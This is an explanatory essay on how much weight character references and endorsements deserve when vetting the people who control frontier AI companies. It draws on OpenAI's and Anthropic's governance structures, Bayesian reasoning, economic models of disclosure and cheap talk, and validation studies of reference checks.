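# Character Vouching as Evidence in Vetting the People Who Control Frontier AI

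## Who controls frontier AI and how their character is vouched for

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, and a few people at each company can decide how to train a model, which safeguards to add and whether to release it. The chief executive usually makes these decisions from day to day, and the directors can replace the chief executive. At some companies, founders or trustees also have enough votes to choose the directors, and a safety committee can stop a release.

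Outsiders rarely see the people who control frontier AI at work. They mostly have the word of someone who does, such as a colleague, an investor or a board chair announcing an appointment. Vouching is one person's assurance, in a letter, an interview, testimony or a public statement, that another is of good character. The person who gives it is the voucher. A vetter is anyone who must judge whether the candidate is fit for the post, such as a board filling a seat, a regulator or an investor. How much should an assurance of good character change a vetter's mind?

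How much weight to give someone's vouching depends partly on how much power the post carries and on who else has checked the person. OpenAI and Anthropic are useful cases because both have built unusual governance structures and published a fair amount about them.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards, one for a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and one for the company it controls, OpenAI Group. The company is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. This structure dates from October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware finished reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

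The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company have largely the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* named eight Foundation directors, including the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and all but one also sat on the company's board. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. In September, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), joined only the Foundation's board.

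Christiano also joined the nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee, which can order extra safeguards and can halt a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has no vote on the company's board. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, is also a member, according to Inside Philanthropy. The chief executive, Altman, or someone he designates still makes the first decision on a release, after an internal group assesses the risks and makes a recommendation (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

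The committee does seem to have used its powers. Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, quoted that testimony with approval but pointed out that OpenAI has never published the contract defining what the committee may block. Formal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later.

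The memorandum contains no procedure for filling the seats of the Foundation, which is at the top of this chain. The company must have a nominating committee of independent directors, but its board itself decides who counts as independent. The public gets an announcement with a quotation from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards.

### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became publicly traded on 19 November 2026. Ordinary investors can buy shares and vote them, but two special shares that have no claim on profits outweigh their votes.

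Seven co-founders hold one of these shares through a jointly owned company. They are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The founders may also name ranked successors in confidence, according to *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026). Shareholders therefore cannot know who might come next or ask anyone about them.

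The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the other special share. Its trustees can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide the other three. In late October 2026, four of the five trustee seats were filled: Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who is chair; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. It is less clear who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus to defer to the board.

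Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its board picked the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing for people with "thoughtfulness, strong character" and an understanding of AI. It did not explain how it tested for strong character. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. They must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive before doing so, and they serve one-year terms so that their peers regularly reconsider them, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The trust agreement is not public, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post published shortly before the listing.

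Anthropic stresses that trustees own no equity and take no share of profits, which is a real safeguard against one kind of pressure. But the selection process is nearly circular. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, the trustees choose most of the directors, and the directors advise on new trustees. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having an independent nominating committee, and the company has put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to a Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. People also move between these organizations. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive. Christiano, now at the OpenAI Foundation, led alignment research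 at OpenAI before becoming one of Anthropic's first five trustees.

As a result, the people best placed to vouch for a trustee or director will often be former colleagues or people who helped choose them. None of this is evidence of bad character in anyone. Frazier called the selection of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### Whether the law tests character

The agreements that bind OpenAI contain no character test, so a habitual liar with no financial ties to the company could satisfy their terms. In California the terms cover independence, conflicts of interest and yearly training for directors who sit on both boards. An independent director is not an employee or manager and has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Delaware's conditions include at least two nonprofit directors who stay off the company's board, and advance notice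 of significant changes in governance (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

Some financial regulators apply a fit-and-proper test, which checks people's honesty, competence and financial soundness before they may take a senior post. The OpenAI agreements do not settle whether a more general statute covers the people who run AI companies. Still, two attorneys general spent about a year reviewing OpenAI's plans and had the leverage to win concessions. They used it to influence the company's structure and left the boards to judge character.

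### The forms vouching takes

The most familiar form is a private reference, in which the vetter speaks in confidence to someone who knows the candidate. The candidate may name this person (a listed reference), or an investigator may find them without the candidate's help (a developed reference). Confidentiality makes it easier to speak frankly, but outsiders cannot tell what the voucher said or whether the vetter consulted anyone.

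Everyone can read a public endorsement, including the candidate, and the voucher usually has their own reasons to want the appointment to be well received. When Stubbs joined Anthropic's trust, Daniela Amodei praised his "intellectual honesty, rigor, and commitment to the truth". The praise may well be accurate, but it is weak evidence, because a company president would not publish a lukewarm assessment of a new trustee.

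In sworn character testimony, a witness tells a court or tribunal under oath that someone is honest or has a reputation for honesty. The other side can cross-examine the witness, and a knowing lie is a crime. But the oath gives limited assurance, because an opinion about someone's character is very hard to prove false. Kolter's sworn evidence about delayed models, by contrast, concerned events, so a lawyer could compare it with minutes and emails.

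In a collective letter, many people sign one text about a person. The signatures often aren't the separate judgments they appear to be, because signers can see who has already signed and may know the person only slightly. Refusing can also be awkward when the letter is about the signer's boss.

Finally, when a respected person joins a board, observers may treat that as an endorsement of the people already there. Christiano tried to prevent that reading in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". He also wrote that the industry, OpenAI included, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Evidently, someone can join a board because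 they are worried. Yet he ended by saying that he was encouraged by how seriously the other directors and the leadership took these issues, which is a mild form of vouching.

### Trustworthiness, competence and good intentions

Trustworthiness means being honest, keeping commitments and not abusing power, even when doing so requires sacrifice and nobody is watching. Most of the praise in recent appointment notices is about competence instead. Taylor called Vélez and Vince "exceptional leaders who have used technology to reshape financial services" and commended Christiano's rigor and technical judgment. When the trust put Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on Anthropic's board, Daniela Amodei noted that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines. Her remark about Stubbs comes closer to trustworthiness, but her example was his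 readiness to follow the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field". This is scientific honesty, which may or may not carry over to a dispute with a powerful company.

Competence is easier to observe than trustworthiness because it shows in results and few people can fake it for years. Trustworthiness is tested only when someone could gain from dishonesty and has a fair chance of getting away with it, which does not happen on most working days. A colleague of ten years may have seen hundreds of demonstrations of skill but hardly any real tests of honesty, and an untrustworthy person has good reason to behave well while the stakes are small. An able person who abuses power will also probably do more damage and hide it better.

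Good intentions also differ from good character. A leader may sincerely want AI to benefit humanity and still mislead a board, perhaps because they think everything depends on their staying in charge, while a leader with no grand purpose may keep every promise. In its share filing, Anthropic described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". A reader who fully accepts this description has learned about the founders' abilities and aims, but would still need to know how they behave when the mission conflicts with a commitment.

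### Base rate and validity

The base rate is the share of untrustworthy people among the candidates before the vetter hears any evidence. If it is 3 in 100, a vetter who approves everyone will be right 97 times in 100 and may mistake this for skill at judging character. For the same reason, a long run of references that turned out to be right proves little when nearly all the candidates were trustworthy.

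Validity measures how well a selection method predicts people's later conduct or performance. It is the correlation between their scores on the method and that outcome, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect). Values in between are easy to overrate. If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve, a method with a validity of 0.3 puts about 60 of every 100 top-half scorers in the top half for later conduct, compared with 50 by chance. Validity also depends on the outcome being predicted, so a reference check that predicts sales or research output fairly well may have almost no validity for fraud.

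Both numbers are unknown for the people who run frontier AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have about two dozen founders, trustees and directors between them, far too few for a correlation, and a serious abuse of power might stay hidden for years. Any estimate has to rely on data from larger groups with records of later conduct, such as employees, holders of security clearances and licensed professionals.

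## How much an endorsement should change a belief

A vetter who knows the base rate has a belief about a candidate before hearing any endorsements. How much an endorsement should change that belief depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that people would give it to a trustworthy candidate divided by the probability that they would give it to an untrustworthy one. If colleagues would praise 90% of trustworthy candidates and 30% of untrustworthy ones, the ratio is 3. If they would praise everybody, the ratio is 1, and the vetter learns nothing from even the warmest praise.

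Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives, is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 9 to 1 mean nine chances that the candidate is trustworthy for every chance that they are not, which is a probability of 90%. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

An endorsement that is three times as likely if a belief is true as if it is false raises odds of 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, or a probability of about 96%. In *Good News and Bad News*, the economist Paul Milgrom (1981) called a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth. A neutral signal does not change any belief. Praise can be neutral even when it is sincere and accurate.

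### Three vouchers out of fifty

Suppose that 9 in 10 candidates for a senior post are trustworthy, though nobody has measured the real share. The candidate has 50 acquaintances, each of whom would vouch with probability 0.9 if the candidate is trustworthy and 0.4 if not. For now, each decides independently. The vetter receives three glowing letters.

In case A, the candidate picked the writers. A trustworthy candidate has about 45 acquaintances willing to write and an untrustworthy one about 20, but each needs only three. The chance that the untrustworthy candidate cannot find three is about five in a billion, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1, and the vetter's belief should stay at 90%.

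In case B, the vetter draws three names at random from the 50, and all three vouch. All three would vouch with probability 0.9³ = 0.729 if the candidate is trustworthy and 0.4³ = 0.064 if not, so the ratio is about 11.4. The odds go from 9 to 1 to about 103 to 1, and the belief rises to 99%, even if the letters are identical to those in case A.

Selection matters less when the candidate has fewer people to choose from:

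| Acquaintances the candidate can choose from | Likelihood ratio of three letters | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 3.1 | 96.6% |
| 10 | 1.2 | 91.5% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 90.0% |

A vetter who cannot choose referees at random can still limit the candidate's choice of them, for instance by asking to hear from the last three people the candidate reported to. Asking for more letters would also work in principle, since only about 1 in 300 untrustworthy candidates with 50 acquaintances could produce 30, but few boards would want to read that many.

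These results are sensitive to the assumed probability of 0.4 that an acquaintance would vouch for an untrustworthy candidate. If it were only 0.02, three letters from hand-picked writers would have a ratio of about 13, slightly better than the random draw in case B. So a defender of listed references has to believe that untrustworthy people can find almost nobody to vouch for them, which seems unlikely for anyone who has risen to the top of a company.

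Case A is what Milgrom called a persuasion game. A salesman knows N facts about a product and can hide any of them but cannot misstate them. If the buyer can tell that a fact is missing, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. But if the buyer can take in only k facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. In vetting, the facts are the acquaintances' opinions, with k = 3 and N = 50. The vetter cannot hold the 47 missing opinions against the candidate, because every candidate leaves out 47.

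*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested Milgrom's reasoning on 414 students. A sender knew whether an urn was red or yellow and saw some balls drawn from it, each with a letter from A to D. Red urns held 45% A's and 10% D's, and yellow urns the reverse. The sender showed up to three balls (or only one, in some sessions) to a receiver, who then estimated the probability that the urn was red. Senders earned more when the estimate was higher, whatever the urn's colour.

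Most senders showed their best balls. Farina and colleagues measured how much these choices revealed by correlating the urn's colour with the guess an ideal receiver would make. The correlation was 0.73 when senders had only three balls to show and 0.39 when they chose three from 50. The real receivers allowed for this selection, but not enough. After seeing a single A, they put the chance of red at 0.82 on average if the sender had held only that ball, and at 0.64 if the sender had picked it from 50. If every sender showed their best ball, the right estimate in the second case would be about 0.50, because almost any 50 balls include an A, even from a yellow urn.

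The correlation of 0.39 was well above the predicted 0.22, partly because some senders would not mislead. When senders chose three from 50 balls, about 17% of them tended to hold back good balls if the urn was yellow, and they earned less as a result. Such scruples probably help a vetter much less. The experiment assigned colours at random, so scrupulous people were as likely as anyone to get a yellow urn. But when the question is whether a candidate is honest, the candidates with something to hide are the least likely to have these scruples.

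Some selection can even make evidence more informative. Senders who chose three balls from ten revealed more (0.82) than senders who had only three, because a yellow urn rarely yields three A's in ten draws, so a mediocre set pointed to a yellow urn. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, proved that the best results from a larger sample can be more or less informative than random ones, depending on how the data are distributed. For a vetter, a lukewarm letter from a listed reference is therefore alarming, because the candidate presumably had nobody better to offer.

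People often overlook evidence that selection has removed. In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke 2017), participants estimated a number from six signals, some of them hidden by a rule that everyone knew. In one round a participant would have seen four signals averaging 130 and could work out that the two hidden ones averaged about 70. Allowing for them gives an estimate of 110, close to the true value of 106. Some participants made this correction in full, but many answered as if the hidden signals did not exist. Most got it right once Enke drew their attention to the hidden signals, without any hint about how to allow for them. Vetters can draw their own attention to missing evidence by asking who is absent from a list of references.

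### What the voucher could have seen

Even randomly chosen acquaintances provide useful evidence only if they know enough about the candidate's conduct. Suppose that people who have never seen the candidate do anything seriously wrong vouch 90% of the time, and people who have seen it never do. For only 40% of acquaintances to endorse an untrustworthy candidate, more than half must have witnessed the misconduct. If only one in ten has seen it, 81% will endorse the candidate. Three random endorsements then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and raise the belief to only 92.5%.

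An old friend may truthfully report that a candidate is generous and loyal, and once drove across the country to help with a move. These are real virtues, but the candidate showed them to someone they liked, when no power or money was at stake. Someone abusing power at an AI company might tell directors that a safety test had been completed when it had not, or sideline the employee who objected. The friend would have no way of knowing about either, but a finance chief, a former deputy or a co-founder who left might.

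A candidate with something to hide can therefore get sincere endorsements from honest people who never saw the conduct in question, without having to find anyone willing to lie.

A vetter may learn less from a candidate's close friend than from an acquaintance. *Job Market Signalling Via Social Ties* (Safi, 2020) models employees who recommend people they know, earning gratitude for doing so but losing reputation if they are inaccurate. In the model, they always rate applicants above their honest estimates. Because the rating scale has a maximum, the strongest and fairly strong applicants all receive it, and the firm cannot tell them apart. Close friends know more about applicants than acquaintances do, but when the loss of reputation for inaccuracy is large enough, the firm can infer less from the friends' recommendations.

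### What the voucher gains or risks

Economists call advice "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by giving it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) proved that a speaker whose interests differ from the listener's will reveal only a range in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the listener does better as the speaker's interests get closer to the listener's own.

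In a simple version of the model, a candidate's trustworthiness can be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the voucher wants the vetter's estimate to be 0.1 higher than the truth. The vetter can then believe at most two different messages, in effect "poor" and "good". Candidates above 0.3 are rated "good", so 70% of candidates get the same praise. If the voucher wants the estimate to be 0.2 too high, the cutoff drops to 0.1 and 90% of candidates get that praise. At 0.25, every candidate gets it, so it gives the vetter no reason to change the estimate.

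Some vouchers want the candidate appointed regardless of the candidate's character. They would use any wording that made the appointment more likely for every candidate, so it would soon stop being evidence about any of them. At the other extreme, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* lecture says that full honesty is possible when speaker and listener want the same thing. A fellow director who will share the blame for a bad appointment is closer to that position than an investor who plans to sell next year.

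Real vouchers can also face consequences for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk, where people can lie freely, to Milgrom's setting, where they can withhold information but not lie. Most vouching falls somewhere in between. *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations* (Câmara, Jia and Raffiee, 2022) models an adviser who gains privately if a firm hires their candidate but loses reputation if the firm later learns that the candidate was bad. In this model, advisers always recommend good candidates, and they also recommend bad ones if the private gain outweighs the loss of reputation.

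In this model, advisers with a high reputation have more to lose, so they lie less and their reputation tends to grow. Those with a low reputation lie more and lose more of it, which Câmara and colleagues call a "reputation trap". But advisers lose reputation only if the firm discovers the lie. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the loss would have to be more than 20 times the private gain to deter a lie. A chief executive's dishonesty can take much longer to discover than a new engineer's poor work.

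Shareholders can gain a lot of money by vouching for a chief executive. Suppose that those who fear a fall in the share price would vouch for 98% of trustworthy chief executives and 90% of untrustworthy ones. Endorsements from three of these shareholders, chosen at random, have a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.3. The shareholders may be sincere, since people find it easy to think well of someone who is making them rich. Praise from a person who would gain by withholding it is much rarer and more informative. If a competitor would vouch for half of trustworthy candidates and a tenth of untrustworthy ones, a single endorsement from that competitor has a likelihood ratio of 5.

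### Five letters from one circle

Endorsements multiply the odds separately only if the people vouching decide independently. People from the same company or group of investors often don't, because they have heard the same stories and would all lose money in a scandal.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) describes a model in which each member of a group follows an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise relies on their own judgment. Suppose five people from one circle all vouch for a candidate who did not choose them, and everyone's own judgment, including the leader's, has the same rates as before (0.9 and 0.4).

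| How the five decide | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges alone | 57.7 | 99.8% |
| Each follows the leader with probability 0.8 | 3.9 | 97.2% |
| All repeat the leader's view | 2.25 | 95.3% |

With a probability of 0.8, the five letters are weaker evidence than two independent ones. A sixth letter from the same circle would multiply the odds by only 1.1, while one from an unconnected acquaintance would multiply them by 2.25. The vetter should therefore seek the next reference outside the circle.

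Correlated errors generally limit how much additional experts can add. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), N equally good experts whose errors have a correlation of ρ carry as much weight as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five experts count as 1.7 and a hundred count as just under 2. Clemen and Winkler had already found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that the upper bounds on what such sources can add "tend to be remarkably low".

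Unanimous endorsement is also less reassuring when the endorsers tend to make the same mistakes. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulated panels of 14 AI advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all 14 are wrong together about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the variables behind their answers, this happens about once in 2,000 questions, and with 0.5, about once in 66. The same arithmetic applies to colleagues who vouch for someone.

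In experiments reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many people count repeated information as if it were new. People can easily make this mistake when they read a letter with hundreds of signatures. The letter may be good evidence that the signers want a leader to stay, but add little about the leader's honesty beyond what the first few signers knew.

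### Praise and damaging reports

In the example with 50 acquaintances, a refusal should change the vetter's belief more than an endorsement. A random acquaintance declines with probability 0.1 if the candidate is trustworthy and 0.6 if not, so a refusal divides the odds that the candidate is trustworthy by 6, while an endorsement multiplies them by only 2.25. If two of three random acquaintances vouch and the third declines, the vetter's belief that the candidate is trustworthy falls from 90% to 88%.

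Criticism also changes the estimate more than praise does in Crawford and Sobel's model. When the voucher wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high, "good" raises the vetter's average estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, while "poor" lowers it to 0.15. Similarly, Farina and colleagues find that when senders have more balls from an urn to choose from, they show bad ones less often, but the bad ones they do show are stronger evidence about what the urn contains. Critics also tend to risk more than admirers, who rarely get sued or lose a job for praising someone.

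A specific first-hand account can count for far more than a refusal. Suppose a former colleague reports that the candidate knowingly gave the board false figures. If such a report would emerge for 20% of untrustworthy candidates but only 1% of trustworthy ones, it divides the odds that the candidate is trustworthy by 20. The five letters from one circle multiply those odds by 3.9, so with both the letters and the report, the belief falls to 63%. A vetter who mistook the letters for five independent pieces of evidence would still be 96% confident and would probably make the appointment. If the candidate had picked the five writers from a large pool, the letters would add almost nothing and the belief would be 31%.

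Adverse reports can be biased too, because an enemy can select detractors just as effectively as a friend can select supporters. A trustworthy candidate with 50 acquaintances has about five who would decline to vouch. An opponent looking for three of them would succeed 89% of the time, so three hand-picked detractors lower the belief only from 90% to 89%. Three refusals in a random draw would lower it to 4%. A well-known chief executive has thousands of former employees and business contacts, so a determined rival or journalist can surely find a few who are bitter.

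Rivals may also invent or exaggerate. If they would produce a convincing false report about one candidate in ten, whatever the candidate's character, the account of the false figures divides the odds by only 2.6. Together with the five letters, it leaves the belief at 93%. Accusers who have compared notes are also no more independent than admirers who know each other. A report's credibility therefore matters a great deal, and it depends mainly on details that the vetter can check, such as a date, a document or the name of another witness.

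Opposing biases can cancel out. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes two litigants who each select evidence for a jury that naively treats it as a random sample. If both sides produce evidence, the jury still reaches the fully informed decision. But vetting seldom works like a trial, because the candidate always has a reason to produce favourable evidence, while there may be nobody with both the knowledge and the motive to produce unfavourable evidence.

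### When vouching deserves real weight

The best argument for listening to insiders is that they know things no record shows. Court files and regulators' databases contain only misconduct that somebody noticed and pursued. A colleague may have seen the candidate correct an error that had made the candidate look good, or keep a promise after it became difficult to keep. A vetter who ignored all such testimony would have mostly evidence of competence.

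An endorsement from one well-placed insider can be nearly as strong evidence as endorsements from three random acquaintances. If the insider would vouch for 90% of trustworthy candidates and only 10% of untrustworthy ones, their endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that a candidate is trustworthy from 90% to almost 99%. For an endorsement to be this informative, the insider must have seen the candidate handle power or money when honesty was against the candidate's interests. The insider must also stand to lose more from a false endorsement than they gain from the appointment, and expect a false endorsement to be discovered while they still care about their reputation. Some hiring experiments create such a stake by paying people according to how well their recruits perform.

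The vetter can also somewhat influence how honest vouchers are. Finding insiders whom the candidate did not name, as security clearance investigators do, helps counter the candidate's selection of favorable vouchers. In the model of Câmara and colleagues, advisers lie less to a firm that has good alternative candidates, because a lie is then less likely to win the job. They also cite a 1985 model by Saloner in which competition between two advisers lets the firm choose as well as if it knew everything they knew. Both models concern ability, so applying them to a candidate's honesty requires a further assumption, but a board with a strong shortlist and several unconnected sources is probably in a better position than one checking its only candidate.

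An endorser's reputational stake can also make them a less reliable source over time. Someone with a reputation to protect has a reason to check a candidate before endorsing them. Once they have endorsed the candidate, they have a reason to explain away bad news, because they will look foolish if the candidate turns out to be dishonest. When a leader comes under suspicion, the people who vouched for them are often the first to defend them. Their later assurances deserve less weight than the original ones, unless they have since learned something new.

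## Do references and letters predict conduct at work?

To apply Bayes' rule to a reference, a vetter has to know how often untrustworthy people get good ones. Validation studies come closest to measuring this. Psychologists score the references people had when they applied for a job or a course, then compare those scores with how those people did later. The studies nearly always measure performance, most often through supervisor ratings, so they bear only indirectly on trustworthiness. But they give a sense of how informative a description from someone who knows the candidate usually is.

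### The standard estimate

Personnel psychologists usually quote a validity of 0.26 for reference checks, from a 1984 review by John Hunter and Ronda Hunter. Squaring that figure shows that references account for about 7% of the variation in job performance. If reference scores and performance both follow a bell curve, about 58 of every 100 people with above-average references become above-average performers, compared with 42 of every 100 with below-average references. A common shortcut gives 63 and 37, but it treats both references and performance as simply good or bad.

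The evidence behind this number is thin. *Reference Reports*, Pajo's 1996 doctoral thesis, describes an earlier review by Reilly and Chao, who averaged seven studies and found a mean validity of 0.18 for performance ratings and 0.08 for staff turnover. Hunter and Hunter used only two correlations to estimate how well references predict how long people stay in a job. Pajo pooled the available studies in a new meta-analysis and found a mean validity of 0.15 before statistical corrections and 0.32 after.

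Results vary a lot around these averages. Mosel and Goheen, who did much of the early research in the 1950s, collected references on 1,193 US civil servants in 12 skilled trades. The correlation between the references and supervisors' later ratings ranged from -0.10 to 0.29 depending on the trade, and averaged 0.12.

The data are also old. The studies behind the 0.26 predate a wave of lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s by former employees who had received bad references. After those lawsuits, many American employers would confirm only job titles and dates. OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel agency, still warns that many employers refuse to give negative information because they fear being sued for defamation. If critical referees now stay silent, leaving mostly praise, references may well predict less than they used to.

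### What the statistical corrections do

Corrections account for the whole gap between Pajo's 0.15 and 0.32, so it matters whether they are justified. One of them allows for errors in the outcome, which is measured by supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors' ratings of the same employee correlate at only about 0.5 to 0.6. This noise makes every predictor look weaker than it is, so researchers divide the validity by the square root of that correlation. The correction seems reasonable, because a board cares about how a candidate will perform and not about one supervisor's impression.

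The more contentious correction is for range restriction. Suppose an employer gives a test to all applicants and hires the top half. The people hired have fairly similar scores, so the correlation between score and performance among them understates how well the test would predict performance across the whole pool. Here the spread of scores among those hired is 60% of the spread among all applicants, and the correction raises the correlation by about two-thirds.

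Most validation studies instead test people who already have the job and whom the employer chose in some other way, perhaps by interview. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, showed that this barely narrows the spread of test scores unless the original selection method correlates very strongly with the test. The right correction for this narrowing, known as range restriction, is generally below 10%. Earlier reviewers had taken large corrections from studies of applicants and applied them to studies of existing staff. For cognitive ability tests, the correction had raised the validity estimate by 42%. That would be justified only if the tests correlated at 0.8 or more with the employers' original selection methods, but the highest correlations that Sackett and colleagues could find between different methods were about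 0.5.

They removed the corrections they could not justify and added newer studies where these existed. Many of the estimates fell:

| Selection method | Earlier validity | Revised validity |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge tests | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Reference checks | 0.26 | no new estimate |

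Sackett and colleagues excluded reference checks, among other methods, for "insufficient information". The 0.26 figure still stands because nobody could re-examine it. It was never corrected for range restriction, because the data did not allow it, so a mistaken correction cannot have inflated it.

Pajo's 0.32 looks more doubtful, because the corrections more than doubled the raw figure of 0.15. Correcting only for disagreement between supervisors, using the reliability of 0.60 that Sackett and colleagues prefer, gives about 0.19, which would put references level with unstructured interviews. The calculation is rough, partly because Pajo pooled studies with different outcomes, but 0.19 is probably a better guess for an ordinary reference than 0.32.

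Other psychologists disputed the revision. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the case against correcting for range restriction in studies of existing staff. Sackett's team replied that they favour the correction whenever researchers know how the employer chose those staff and from what pool, but the original studies seldom report this. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower figures but called any use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice". On that view, we should use Pajo's raw 0.15.

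A vetter does not need to settle this dispute, because references are a weak guide to performance under either estimate. At a validity of 0.15, about 55 of every 100 people with above-average references become above-average performers, and at 0.32, about 60 do.

### Letters for students

Universities have more data on letters than employers do, because they keep records of both applications and results. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions* (Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones, 2014) compared letters with later grades, performance ratings, research output and degree completion, and found generally positive but weak correlations. Even this literature is small. The largest of these analyses pooled 16 studies and most pooled five or six, according to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?*

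The letters also add little to what admissions officers already know from grades and test scores. *Levels of Recommendation for Students and Academic Performance in Medical School* followed 236 students at Jefferson Medical College and compared the strength of their letters with their grades, their licensing exam scores and ratings of their clinical competence in the year after graduation. The letters did not improve predictions that already used undergraduate science grades. The strength of a letter mostly tracked those grades.

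An accurate letter can still be useless to someone who has read the file. When an investor praises a chief executive for tripling revenue, for example, the board learns nothing new because it has already seen the accounts.

Kuncel and colleagues did find that letters added something for one outcome, whether students finished their degrees. They attribute this to motivation, which matters a lot for finishing a degree. Perhaps a teacher sees persistence that a test score does not capture. This is the most encouraging result in the literature for anyone who hopes vouchers know something about character. But finishing a degree is in the student's own interest, and a dishonest student can do it as well as an honest one.

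### Lenient writers

Referees give generous ratings. *Automated Online Reference Checks* (2021), a conference poster, analysed 354 references for 181 job candidates, in which referees rated overall performance from 1 to 9. Former supervisors gave an average of 8.37, and family and friends gave 8.83. Averages this close to the maximum make it hard to tell good candidates from very good ones.

Part of this generosity depends on who will read the letter. In a 1984 experiment by Ceci and Peters, which Pajo describes, students asked their faculty advisers for three recommendations over three months, supposedly for three different universities. The forms were identical except that one had a different confidentiality marking. Advisers rated the same student lower on most scales when they believed the student would not see the form. When someone publicly endorses a chief executive, the executive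 can read the endorsement, and so can everyone else.

Referees who have doubts about a candidate often change the subject rather than lie. Peres and Garcia extracted 170 adjectives from 625 letters for engineering applicants. They then asked 100 supervisors how well each adjective described their best engineer, and another 100 how well it described their worst. Words for mental agility distinguished the best engineers from the worst most clearly, while words for being cooperative and considerate did so least. Peres and Garcia suspected that referees who thought an applicant unqualified would fall back on calling them a nice person. This is a problem for vetters interested in character, because warm words about someone's personality may mean that the writer had nothing better to say.

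A letter can also reveal more about its writer than about its subject. In 1981, Baxter and colleagues had a panel of judges rate letters for applicants to graduate school. By Pajo's account, letters by one writer about different students resembled each other more than letters by different writers about the same student, which agreed very little. The judges agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.55 to 0.79, which would have hidden some of the agreement between writers. Still, the longer the writers had known the students, the less consistent their letters were with each other and the less they distinguished between students.

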